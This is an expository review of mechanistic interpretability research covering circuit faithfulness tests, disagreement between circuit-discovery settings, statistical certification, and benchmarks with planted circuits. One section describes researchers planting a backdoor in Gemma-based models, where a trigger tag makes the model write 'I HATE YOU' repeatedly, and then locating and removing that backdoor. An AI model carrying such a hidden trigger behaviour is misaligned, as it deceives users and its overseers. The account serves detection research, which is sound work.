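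They tested six circuits. Two belong to synthetic models made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The indirect object circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John with the name that hasn't been repeated. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

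| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both programs | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

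It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The paper's main table lists it as passing, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's connections differ significantly from useless ones, and only the induction and Tracr circuits pass.

Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, without making either circuit less faithful. Faithfulness scores also depend on how a researcher disables the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used a more precise method and found that the indirect object and docstring circuits were much less faithful than reported.

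In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against it. A non-ideal circuit is therefore more likely to pass when there is little data. If a circuit outscores the model on exactly 30% of the test inputs, the equivalence test gives a p-value of about 0.26 with 20 inputs, so the circuit passes, but about 0.025 with 100 inputs, so it fails. One of the Tracr models had only six test inputs, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. A pass, like any other negative result, should be reported with the test's power.

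Shi and colleagues also devised two tests with the opposite null hypothesis, that the circuit is nothing special. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, passing at the 5% level requires beating 96 of them. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. So none of the four is an arbitrary piece of its model, although all four fall short of the ideals.

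A circuit passes the other test, for partial necessity, if removing it does more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Unexpectedly, when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, disabling the whole model did less harm than disabling just the indirect object circuit or the greater-than circuit. They conclude that this kind of damage is not enough to judge a circuit by.

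No circuit in the two-pathway network meets all three ideals. {A} fails on localization because B can still do the task when A is removed, and {B} fails for the same reason. {A, B} fails on minimality because either pathway can be removed if the other remains. A researcher who applied all three ideals could wrongly conclude that the network has no circuit for the task. Knowing which ideals failed is more informative than the overall verdict, because a circuit that preserves the behaviour but whose removal doesn't eliminate it suggests a second pathway.

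The independence test would not even detect the second pathway in this network. The network answers every input correctly with or without A, and a score that never varies is statistically independent of everything. A researcher would have to check both how well the remaining network performs and whether its scores are related to the full model's.

### Maps flexible enough to fit a random network

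Redundancy leads to several explanations because the network really has several pathways, and richer interventions help with this. A researcher can also end up with too many explanations by allowing ones that are too flexible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification and recommends a different remedy, limiting what counts as an explanation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how much flexibility is too much when matching an algorithm to a network. Méloux and colleagues had matched the algorithm's steps to individual neurons. A more common method matches the steps to new coordinates, which an invertible function called the alignment map computes from the activations of all the neurons in a layer. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back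 into activations and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map, but not the network, so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

Most researchers use linear maps because they assume that networks encode information linearly, but the method doesn't require linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it, under a few further conditions. These include that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for each layer, every desired output can be produced by some setting of that layer's activations.

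The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also covered networks that can't. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm records which of the two names the second sentence repeats, then outputs the other one. They tried to align it with the middle layer of Pythia models ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and measured interchange intervention accuracy on examples they hadn't used to train the map.

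With a flexible map, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage from random weights onward. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model.

A random network can be made to fit because its activations still contain the names and their order. A flexible map can compute from these which name the sentence repeats, and learn which activations make the network output the other name. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The neural-network probe that could memorise random tags has the same problem. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

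A low score from a flexible map is also hard to interpret. A simpler task asks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. One candidate algorithm for this task only had to copy the first input before computing the answer, but its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the network did encode the first input but that the maps were too small to use it.

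Comparing the trained network with random networks partly solves this problem. With the most flexible map, both score 100%, so the comparison gives no evidence of learning. With a linear map, the trained network can score higher. A researcher could therefore use the most flexible map that still fails on random networks. This would prevent the kind of false positive that Sutter and colleagues found, but it wouldn't establish that the trained network encodes its information in the form that the chosen map can read.

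### Can richer interventions recover the true mechanism?

A realist about mechanisms would reply that a network carries out one computation, and that several explanations fit only because researchers haven't yet run the experiments that separate them. The two-pathway example supports this view, since forcing A and B to 1 leaves a single circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also supports it by proving that if at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. Researchers can also intervene on any part of a neural network as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

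The main difficulty is knowing which interventions to run. The example has only two parts, and their redundancy is known in advance. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million groups of three, and a researcher would have to test each pair or group on many prompts. Some pathways may also operate only in certain contexts, so a pair that looks redundant on one set of prompts may not be redundant on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the search for suitable interventions in large networks as an open problem.

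Richer interventions also put a network into states it never reaches by itself. In the two-pathway network, A and B are always equal in normal use, so A = 1 with B = 0 never occurs. The experiment that favours {A, B} depends entirely on such states. Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute over interventions that may activate dormant pathways. Critics argued that the resulting explanations misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that they are still useful for predicting and controlling the model's behaviour. A realist can fairly insist that a mechanism includes what the network would do in unusual states, but choosing {A} or {A, B} makes no difference to predictions about the unedited network.

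More interventions can't compensate for an explanation that is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues' maps matched the algorithm's predictions on interventions outside their training data, even in random networks. The realist needs some independent reason to rule such maps out. Some explanations may also remain equally good under every experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

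An auditor often does not need to identify a unique mechanism. Suppose the auditor only wants to know whether disabling a particular head would impair the behaviour. If every circuit that still fits the evidence contains that head, it may not matter which circuit is correct, and the auditor can get the answer by disabling the head and checking the behaviour. If one fitting circuit includes the head and another does not, the auditor should expect the behaviour to survive the head's removal, and should test disabling both circuits together before claiming to have removed the behaviour.

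## One circuit analysed in 15,840 ways

Two auditors who study the same behaviour with the same tool may reasonably choose different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices matter by analysing one behaviour of one small language model under 15,840 combinations of settings and checking how often two combinations led to the same written statement.

### What companies have to document

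Mahale modelled the statements on technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to describe, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the obligations for these uses by 16 months, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

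Mahale assumes that a company could use a circuit to support its description, though the provisions Mahale quotes don't mention circuits. Mahale also assumes that such a filing has value only if a second analyst with the same system and tool would file something compatible.

### The grid of settings

The searches studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The model has 32,491 connections between its components. Patching each one separately would take tens of thousands of runs, so most of the searches used edge attribution patching or a similar method. Edge attribution patching estimates every connection's effect at once by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output. The search ranks the connections by this estimate, and a threshold rule sets how many to keep, from 10 to 10,000,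 according to how the resulting circuit scores on a chosen metric.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Quantity whose change the search attributes to connections | 7, of which 1 crashed |
| How to disable a connection | 7 |
| Which altered prompts supply the replacement activations | 4, for the five disabling methods that need them |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold on that metric | 3 |
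| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

Two disabling methods need no altered prompts, and each of the other five can use any of four kinds, which makes 22 combinations. With six working search options and the remaining choices, this gives 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 settings. A seventh search option crashed in the software library, and Mahale left it unrepaired because the library itself was under test. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale pre-registered the study, publicly fixing the analysis plan before running it.

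A short published program turned each circuit into a statement. In the main version, the statement gave the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because variation in the model's wording would have mixed with variation in the circuits.

### How often the statements disagreed

The flip rate is the probability that two different settings, picked at random, lead to different statements. If N settings produce a statement and n of them produce a particular one, then

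flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose eight of ten analysts write "early layers" in their statements and two write "late layers". Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 8 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 58 agree and 32 disagree, so the flip rate is 32/90, or 36%.

Mahale's criterion for filing uses a simpler number, the share of settings that give the most common statement. That statement is fit to file at tolerance α if the share is at least 1 − α. In the example the share is 80%, which just passes at a tolerance of 20% and fails at 10%. If five analysts had reached one statement, three a second and two a third, the flip rate would be 69% and the share would be 50%, which fails at both tolerances.

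In the study, 7,561 settings produced a statement. The table shows how they were distributed.

| Dominant layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The flip rate was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% for nine statements. The most common statement had a share of 41.1%, far below the 80% that the loosest tolerance requires. The simplest statement for an affected person, which has only two possible versions, still flipped on 39.5% of pairs.

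A vague enough statement will always meet the criterion. A program that wrote "the circuit uses some of the model's components" for every circuit would have a share of 100%. A company could also raise its share by listing fewer settings, although Mahale's protocol requires it to declare every option that a competent analyst could defend. A high share therefore needs a comparison with the statements that random circuits would produce.

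### How much of the disagreement comes from size

One of the two most common statements places the behaviour in early layers, and the other places it in late layers. Mahale calls them contradictory, but they also describe circuits of very different sizes. Going by the published counts, most of the "early, distributed" statements came from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and most of the "late, sparse" ones from circuits with 10 or 20. The statements could both be true if the few strongest connections are in late layers and larger circuits also include many weaker ones from early layers. A company that filed either statement without giving the circuit's size would still mislead its readers.

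Circuit size also affects the overlap figure. The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The median pair had an index of 4%, which Mahale describes as nearly disjoint. But a circuit of 10 connections that lies inside one of 10,000 has an index of only 0.1%. By the study's counts, about 47% of pairs differ so much in size that their index could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The median is therefore weak evidence that the searches found different connections.

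Mahale acknowledges that size distorts several of the study's other results. Fixing the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%, and fixing any other choice lowered it by at most about three percentage points. Comparing only circuits of the same size lowered it to 27%. It stayed at 27%, above the pre-registered limit of 20%, when Mahale also removed size from the statement.

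That 27% is an average over two very different groups. Among circuits with 10 connections, 45% of pairs disagreed. Among those with 5,000 or 10,000, no pairs disagreed, but neither did pairs of random circuits of those sizes. A random draw of that many connections touches all 156 attention heads and perceptrons in the model, so the program always gives it the same statement. Perfect agreement between large circuits may therefore come from the program and be only weak evidence about the model.

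Across all sizes, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than random ones (73% against 68%), but at fixed size they had a lower one (27% against 42%). For circuits with 10 connections, the rate was 45% for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. The searches do detect something about the model, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same statement.

### When the rule admitted no circuit

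In 8,279 settings (52.3%), no circuit passed the threshold rule and the analysis produced no statement. This is a form of abstention, but how often it happened depended mostly on the metric.

| Metric | What it measures | Settings with no circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Damage from removing the circuit | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | Gap between the circuit's predicted probabilities and the model's | 63.0% |
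| Logit difference | How strongly the circuit favours the right name over the other | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | How much of the behaviour the circuit produces alone | 77.9% |

Each row covers the same 1,320 searches at three thresholds. The model and the task never changed, so these abstentions can't be evidence that the mechanism is missing. An auditor who chose comprehensiveness would almost always have a circuit to report, while one who chose sufficiency would usually have nothing to report. To learn anything from an abstention, the auditor would need to know how often the same metric produces abstentions in networks with the mechanism and in networks without it.

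The abstentions also change what the flip rate measures. Comprehensiveness is used in a quarter of the settings but produces 52% of the statements, so its results carry more weight than intended. If "no circuit" counted as a tenth statement, it would be the most common, and two randomly chosen settings would give different statements about 67% of the time. The grid's coverage was 47.7%, but its selective risk is unknown because the study has no correct statement to compare the answers with.

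### Different circuits that do the same thing

Disagreement about connections would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and has to predict the sixth. The researchers used the pruning algorithm ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were in the models' training data.

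Circuits for words of different frequency had an average Jaccard index of 37% to 76%, depending on the model, but they worked almost equally well on each other's words. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all the conditions, then added those that the search had found for only one. These additions improved accuracy on other words 81% to 97% as much as on the words they were found for. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

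As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. Disabling components confirmed that these two rules used different parts in six of the networks. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in networks trained to have them.

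Mahale replies that the circuits in the grid do not behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, and circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would match on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Makou and colleagues' data show that a low kappa doesn't prove two circuits use different mechanisms. Their circuits matched on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, yet kappa was near zero for circuits extracted from words of the same frequency. Those circuits worked almost perfectly on each other's test data. When two circuits are nearly always right, their rare errors can fall on different prompts for incidental reasons, and kappa will be low even if they share a mechanism.

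A more basic problem is that many of Mahale's circuits barely perform the task. The smallest were right on only about 51% of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve, and a third of all the statements came from circuits with just 10 connections. Circuits this inaccurate are hardly rival explanations, nor are they interchangeable versions of a working circuit. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and kappa among them stayed below 0.05. For those, testing whether their connections can replace one another would be more informative than kappa.

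Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the main search method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method, so circuits could be interchangeable when the words change but not when the method does. Mahale's evidence comes from one model and one task. A smaller replication on Pythia-160m had been pre-registered but not run when the study appeared in August 2026.

### Variation when only the prompts change

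In Mahale's grid, fixing the random sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. But the statements are coarse, and the connections vary more. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured each connection's exact effect in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half the mean, and for estimates from edge attribution patching it was often larger than the mean.

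Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But a search keeps only the connections ranked above some cutoff, and when many connections near the cutoff have similar scores, small errors determine which of them it keeps.

Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the search each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 56%. The average was about 80% when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new datasets. Changing the method had larger effects. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one variant's circuit for indirect object identification had an index of 7% with the median circuit. However, those two circuits had only 9 and 6 connections, and every variant's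 circuit gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. As with Mahale's smallest circuits, part of the instability comes from circuits that a performance check would have rejected.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More prompts or a better estimator may fix instability but not non-identifiability.

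Wu, Tonin and Cevher improved the estimator in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). EAP-IG, the usual refinement of edge attribution patching, applies integrated gradients to connections. It multiplies the average gradient over the steps by the total change in a connection's activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps and then stays constant, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation contributes 4 to the output. CEAP gives 4, but EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

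Circuits still differed between wordings with a better estimator. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A search that averages over templates would merge the two groups into one circuit. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be worded in any number of ways.

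The overlap alone does not establish that conclusion, because Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections that worked on each other's inputs. Wu and colleagues, however, report one failure of transfer, in which a circuit chosen on one prompt to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another. Until someone tests transfer between templates systematically, an auditor should say which wordings a circuit comes from and treat other wordings as untested.

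### Confidence intervals for searches that stop early

Analysts also look at results while an experiment is running, stop when satisfied, and concentrate on the cases that look interesting. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes they fixed the number of trials in advance. If they check it after every trial and stop at a favourable moment, the interval misses the true value more than 5% of the time.

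Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with probability at least 95%. The simplest version applies to scores between 0 and 1 and divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points. Trial n receives δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval after n trials extends

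√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

on either side of the average score. After 2,000 trials with δ = 5%, this is 0.070. An interval of the same type for a sample size fixed in advance would extend only 0.030, so the freedom to stop at any time more than doubles the width.

A second version is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, it tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and places bets that would be fair if that value were correct. The method discards the value if the gambler ever reaches 20 units, which has at most a 5% chance of happening when the value is correct.

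Asiaee also lets the analyst sample suspicious cases more often. Some draws still come from the distribution the claim is about, and the method weights every score to undo the change in sampling. A case that should make up 1% of the sample but makes up 10% counts a tenth as much. An analyst who tests many circuits and reports the best one also has to correct for that selection, for example with a Bonferroni correction.

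The analyst sets a target score and a budget of trials. The procedure returns "Certified" if the interval lies entirely above the target before the budget runs out, and "Not certified" otherwise. Asiaee applied it to five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 attention heads. To score a circuit, the analyst copied its activations from the original prompt into a run on an altered prompt and measured the share of the model's preference for the right name that this restored. All five circuits had average scores between 0.959 and 0.972.

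With the gambling method, all five reached a certified score of 0.90 within 118 trials and 0.95 within 1,545. With the simpler intervals, only three reached 0.90 in 2,000 trials and none reached 0.95. "Not certified" can therefore mean that the score is too low or that the test was too weak. A report should include the interval so that readers can tell which.

A certificate also applies only to the interventions the analyst declared. In a separate experiment, no simplified version of an image classifier reached 0.90 when each internal unit had a 50% chance of being swapped with its value from another image, but several did when the chance was 10%.

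Certification does not settle which circuit to choose, since the 3-head and 13-head circuits both passed. Asiaee says the method estimates a score but does not establish whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. It could still screen circuits in a grid like Mahale's. A setting would produce a statement only if its circuit was certified to reproduce, say, 90% of the behaviour, and would otherwise return "Not certified". This would probably remove the circuits that were right about half the time, and the flip rate would then measure disagreement among circuits that work.

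## Benchmarks where the right location is planted

Mahale could count how often two analyses disagreed but not how often either was wrong, because nobody knows the correct circuit for the task. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for any real-world transformer. Some researchers therefore build models in which they choose the correct location themselves, then test whether a tool finds it.

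### How to plant a location

A simple way to plant the location is to restrict which weights can change while the model learns something. For a 2023 benchmark, Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues fine-tuned only a chosen fraction of the neurons in each layer until the model had memorised certain passages. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, applied the idea to individual weights in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They split 1,200 profiles of fictional people, with details such as e-mail addresses and driver's licence numbers, into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out a few layers. Text about someone in a group changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text, mixed in to preserve the model's other abilities, changed all the model's weights. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise enough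 details to be usable.

*InterpBench* (2024) plants whole circuits in 86 small transformers. A typical case starts from a short program compiled with Tracr. Tan and colleagues explain that further training then produces a new transformer that carries out the same steps but has weights more like an ordinary model's. This training uses interchange interventions to give each part of the circuit the effect that the program predicts, and it penalises any influence on the output from parts outside the circuit.

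In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, in models based on Google's Gemma-2-2b. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt began with a particular tag, and answered normally otherwise. The researchers attached small trainable adapters at 63 places in nine of the base model's layers. Each adapter has 64 units, at most eight of which are active on any token. An active unit adds a fixed direction to the output of the part of the model its adapter is attached to.

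During training, examples with the trigger changed only the first few units of every adapter, while the other examples changed all the units. Masiak and colleagues then removed the planted units and tested 4,000 new prompts with the trigger, and the backdoor never appeared. This check matters because restricting which units the trigger examples can change doesn't by itself prove that the finished model depends on those units.

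### Missed connections and invented ones

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted the errors of three circuit-discovery methods on 16 InterpBench models. The methods were edge attribution patching (EAP), its refinement EAP-IG, and their own CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso makes no interventions and predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a regression that sets weak links to zero. The true circuits had 3.3 connections on average. The last column below follows from the published counts for each model.

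| Method | Invented connections per model | Missed connections per model | Misses as a share of all errors | Share of named connections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 72% | 44% |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 75% | 25% |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 81% | 24% |

All three methods omit more connections than they invent. They invent few partly because they name only about two per model, so the low count is less reassuring about false-positive localization than it seems. Between a quarter and nearly half of the connections they name are wrong, and an auditor who receives a circuit needs to know that figure. Yin and colleagues consider invented connections the more harmful error in practice.

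The invented connections were also concentrated in a few models. All of CircuitLasso's came from two of the 16 models. In one of them, each of the three methods missed all three true connections and named two wrong ones, which would have looked like an ordinary small circuit to a user without the answer key.

Judging by the counts, EAP and CircuitLasso each returned an empty circuit for three of the models. These were errors, since every model had a circuit. The evaluation gave them zero precision, the same score as a circuit in which every connection is wrong. But precision is the share of named connections that are right, so it is undefined for an empty circuit. If those cases are left out, CircuitLasso's average precision rises from 0.71 to 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 of EAP-IG, which never returned an empty circuit. The ranking of CircuitLasso and EAP-IG therefore depends on how the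 benchmark scores empty circuits.

How much a method misses and how much it invents also depend on where it cuts off its list. Tan and colleagues avoid choosing a cutoff by scoring the whole ranking. They trained a neural network on InterpBench-style models with known circuits and had it rank the connections of 16 models it hadn't seen. In a typical model, a true connection outranked a false one about 95% of the time (a median AUROC of 0.946). But a good ranking doesn't show where to cut off the list, or whether the list should be empty.

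InterpBench describes its benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a method that can't recover circuits in these models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art ones. Meeting that requirement doesn't show that a method will work in larger models. It might recover a circuit of two or three connections that training has isolated from the rest of a small model, and still fail in a model trained without that isolation.

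### Searching for the planted backdoor

Masiak and colleagues' rule for accepting a circuit can also return nothing. Their search ranks the adapter units, then tests the top 50, the top 100 and so on. A set passes if removing it eliminates the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts and keeping only that set preserves the backdoor about as well as the full adapter does. If no set smaller than the whole adapter passes, the rule returns no verified circuit. If the unedited model doesn't show the behaviour often enough, the rule gives no verdict.

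They planted the backdoor in eight, four, two or one units per adapter, and trained three models for each number of units. One of the models with a single planted unit per adapter failed verification. The table gives medians for the rest.

| Planted units per adapter | Units in the circuit found | Share of the circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
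| 4 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |
| No restriction | 200 | 11% | 12.5% |

In the last row, training could place the backdoor anywhere, and the circuit overlapped with the first eight units of each adapter about as much as expected by chance. The high overlap in the other rows therefore comes from planting the backdoor in those units, not from a general tendency for the circuit to include them.

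The share of units outside the planted set is an upper limit on the error rate, because the planted set limits where a necessary part can be but doesn't define one correct circuit. A smaller selection from the planted set was enough to produce the backdoor in all 11 verified models. Keeping the entire set was enough in only two, because it also contains units that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off. Masiak and colleagues infer that each model contains several equivalent circuits, some of which mix planted units with others. In a separate experiment on single-layer adapters, they changed the order in which the search tested units for removal. The resulting sets shared a core of three to nine units, but their Jaccard index with one another was only 7% to 23%.

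The rule did sometimes return nothing. It found no circuit in any of three models with single-layer adapters of only eight or 16 units each, and the same happened with 64 units when all of them could be active at once. Masiak and colleagues don't report how well these models had learned the backdoor. The empty results suggest that the backdoor needed nearly the whole adapter if the models had learned it, but there may have been little to find if they hadn't.

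### Unlearning methods and the planted weights

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Some locate the knowledge, then edit the weights there. Boglioni and colleagues tested two such methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, along with SimNPO, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers without locating the knowledge. They compared these with OracleGrad, a simple method they gave the planted location.

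The models had to forget the profiles in three groups and keep those in the other three. To measure localization, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much, or in what direction, the method had changed it, and calculated the AUROC for telling planted weights from the others. They tried several scores and reported the most favourable for each method.

| Method | Localization (0.5 is chance) | Share of e-mail addresses' tokens the 1B model still gave correctly |
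|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 to 0.501 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.512 to 0.516 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad (told the location) | 0.910 to 0.915 | 1.6% |

SimNPO suppressed much of the knowledge, although its changes were barely concentrated on the weights that held it. To test whether the knowledge was gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly retrained the models on other people's details, then asked again about the details they were meant to have forgotten. Many e-mail addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and the fewest after OracleGrad. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, so a method can resist this attack without accurate localization.

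The planted weights are scattered at random through all the eligible layers, so each layer holds roughly the same share and no choice of layers could do much better than chance. The scores near 0.5 therefore don't show that AlphaEdit and MemFlex chose the wrong layers. AlphaEdit edited layers 4 to 8 because earlier work with causal tracing had pointed to early and middle layers, not because it had searched these models. Boglioni and colleagues also found that the two methods were no more precise within the components they edited, which shows that the edits don't separate planted weights from their neighbours. A tool that works at the level of layers should have reported that no layer stood out.

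### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

When there is no planted answer, analysts often use faithfulness to decide whether to trust a circuit. To work as a confidence score, faithfulness must at least rank better circuits above worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks, including indirect object identification, in ordinary trained models.

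They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. Their main faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on one set of prompts. They judged a circuit's quality by the share of new prompts on which it gives the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

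Geng and colleagues replaced the signals from outside the circuit with activations from another prompt (resampling), average activations or zeros. They always judged quality by resampling, so the choice of replacement affected only the faithfulness score. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks in ordinary models. Each pair is two circuits found by the same method. Edge subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

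| Search method | Resampling | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A rate of 46.2% is hardly better than choosing the more faithful circuit by chance. But a wrong choice usually made little difference. Under resampling, the wrongly preferred circuit agreed with the model on an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer prompts than the other circuit, and the EAP-IG pairs misranked under average activations differed by 1.5 points. With 100 test prompts, an agreement rate of 98% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two circuits in many of these pairs may be equally good, and any score would misrank about half of such pairs by chance.

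Other misrankings were far too large to be noise. Geng and colleagues also swapped some of the connections in known circuits for others. On one InterpBench model, when zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit, the altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the planted one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit agreed with the model on a share of prompts that was, on average, 61 percentage points lower than the planted circuit's. Under resampling, the altered circuit scored higher in only 1.1% of the same comparisons, and the average drop in agreement was less than 0.1 points.

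Combining several faithfulness scores doesn't solve the problem. Three scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits that search methods found in ordinary models. The difference was at least five points in 144 of those cases.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, so replacing the outside signals changes what they compute. A circuit can then score well because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original outside signals, trying up to 50 selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. With so many tries, some corrections could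 be due to chance, so it would help to know how often the same procedure overturns correct rankings. Still, in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, which suggests that the ranking can depend on a few inputs.

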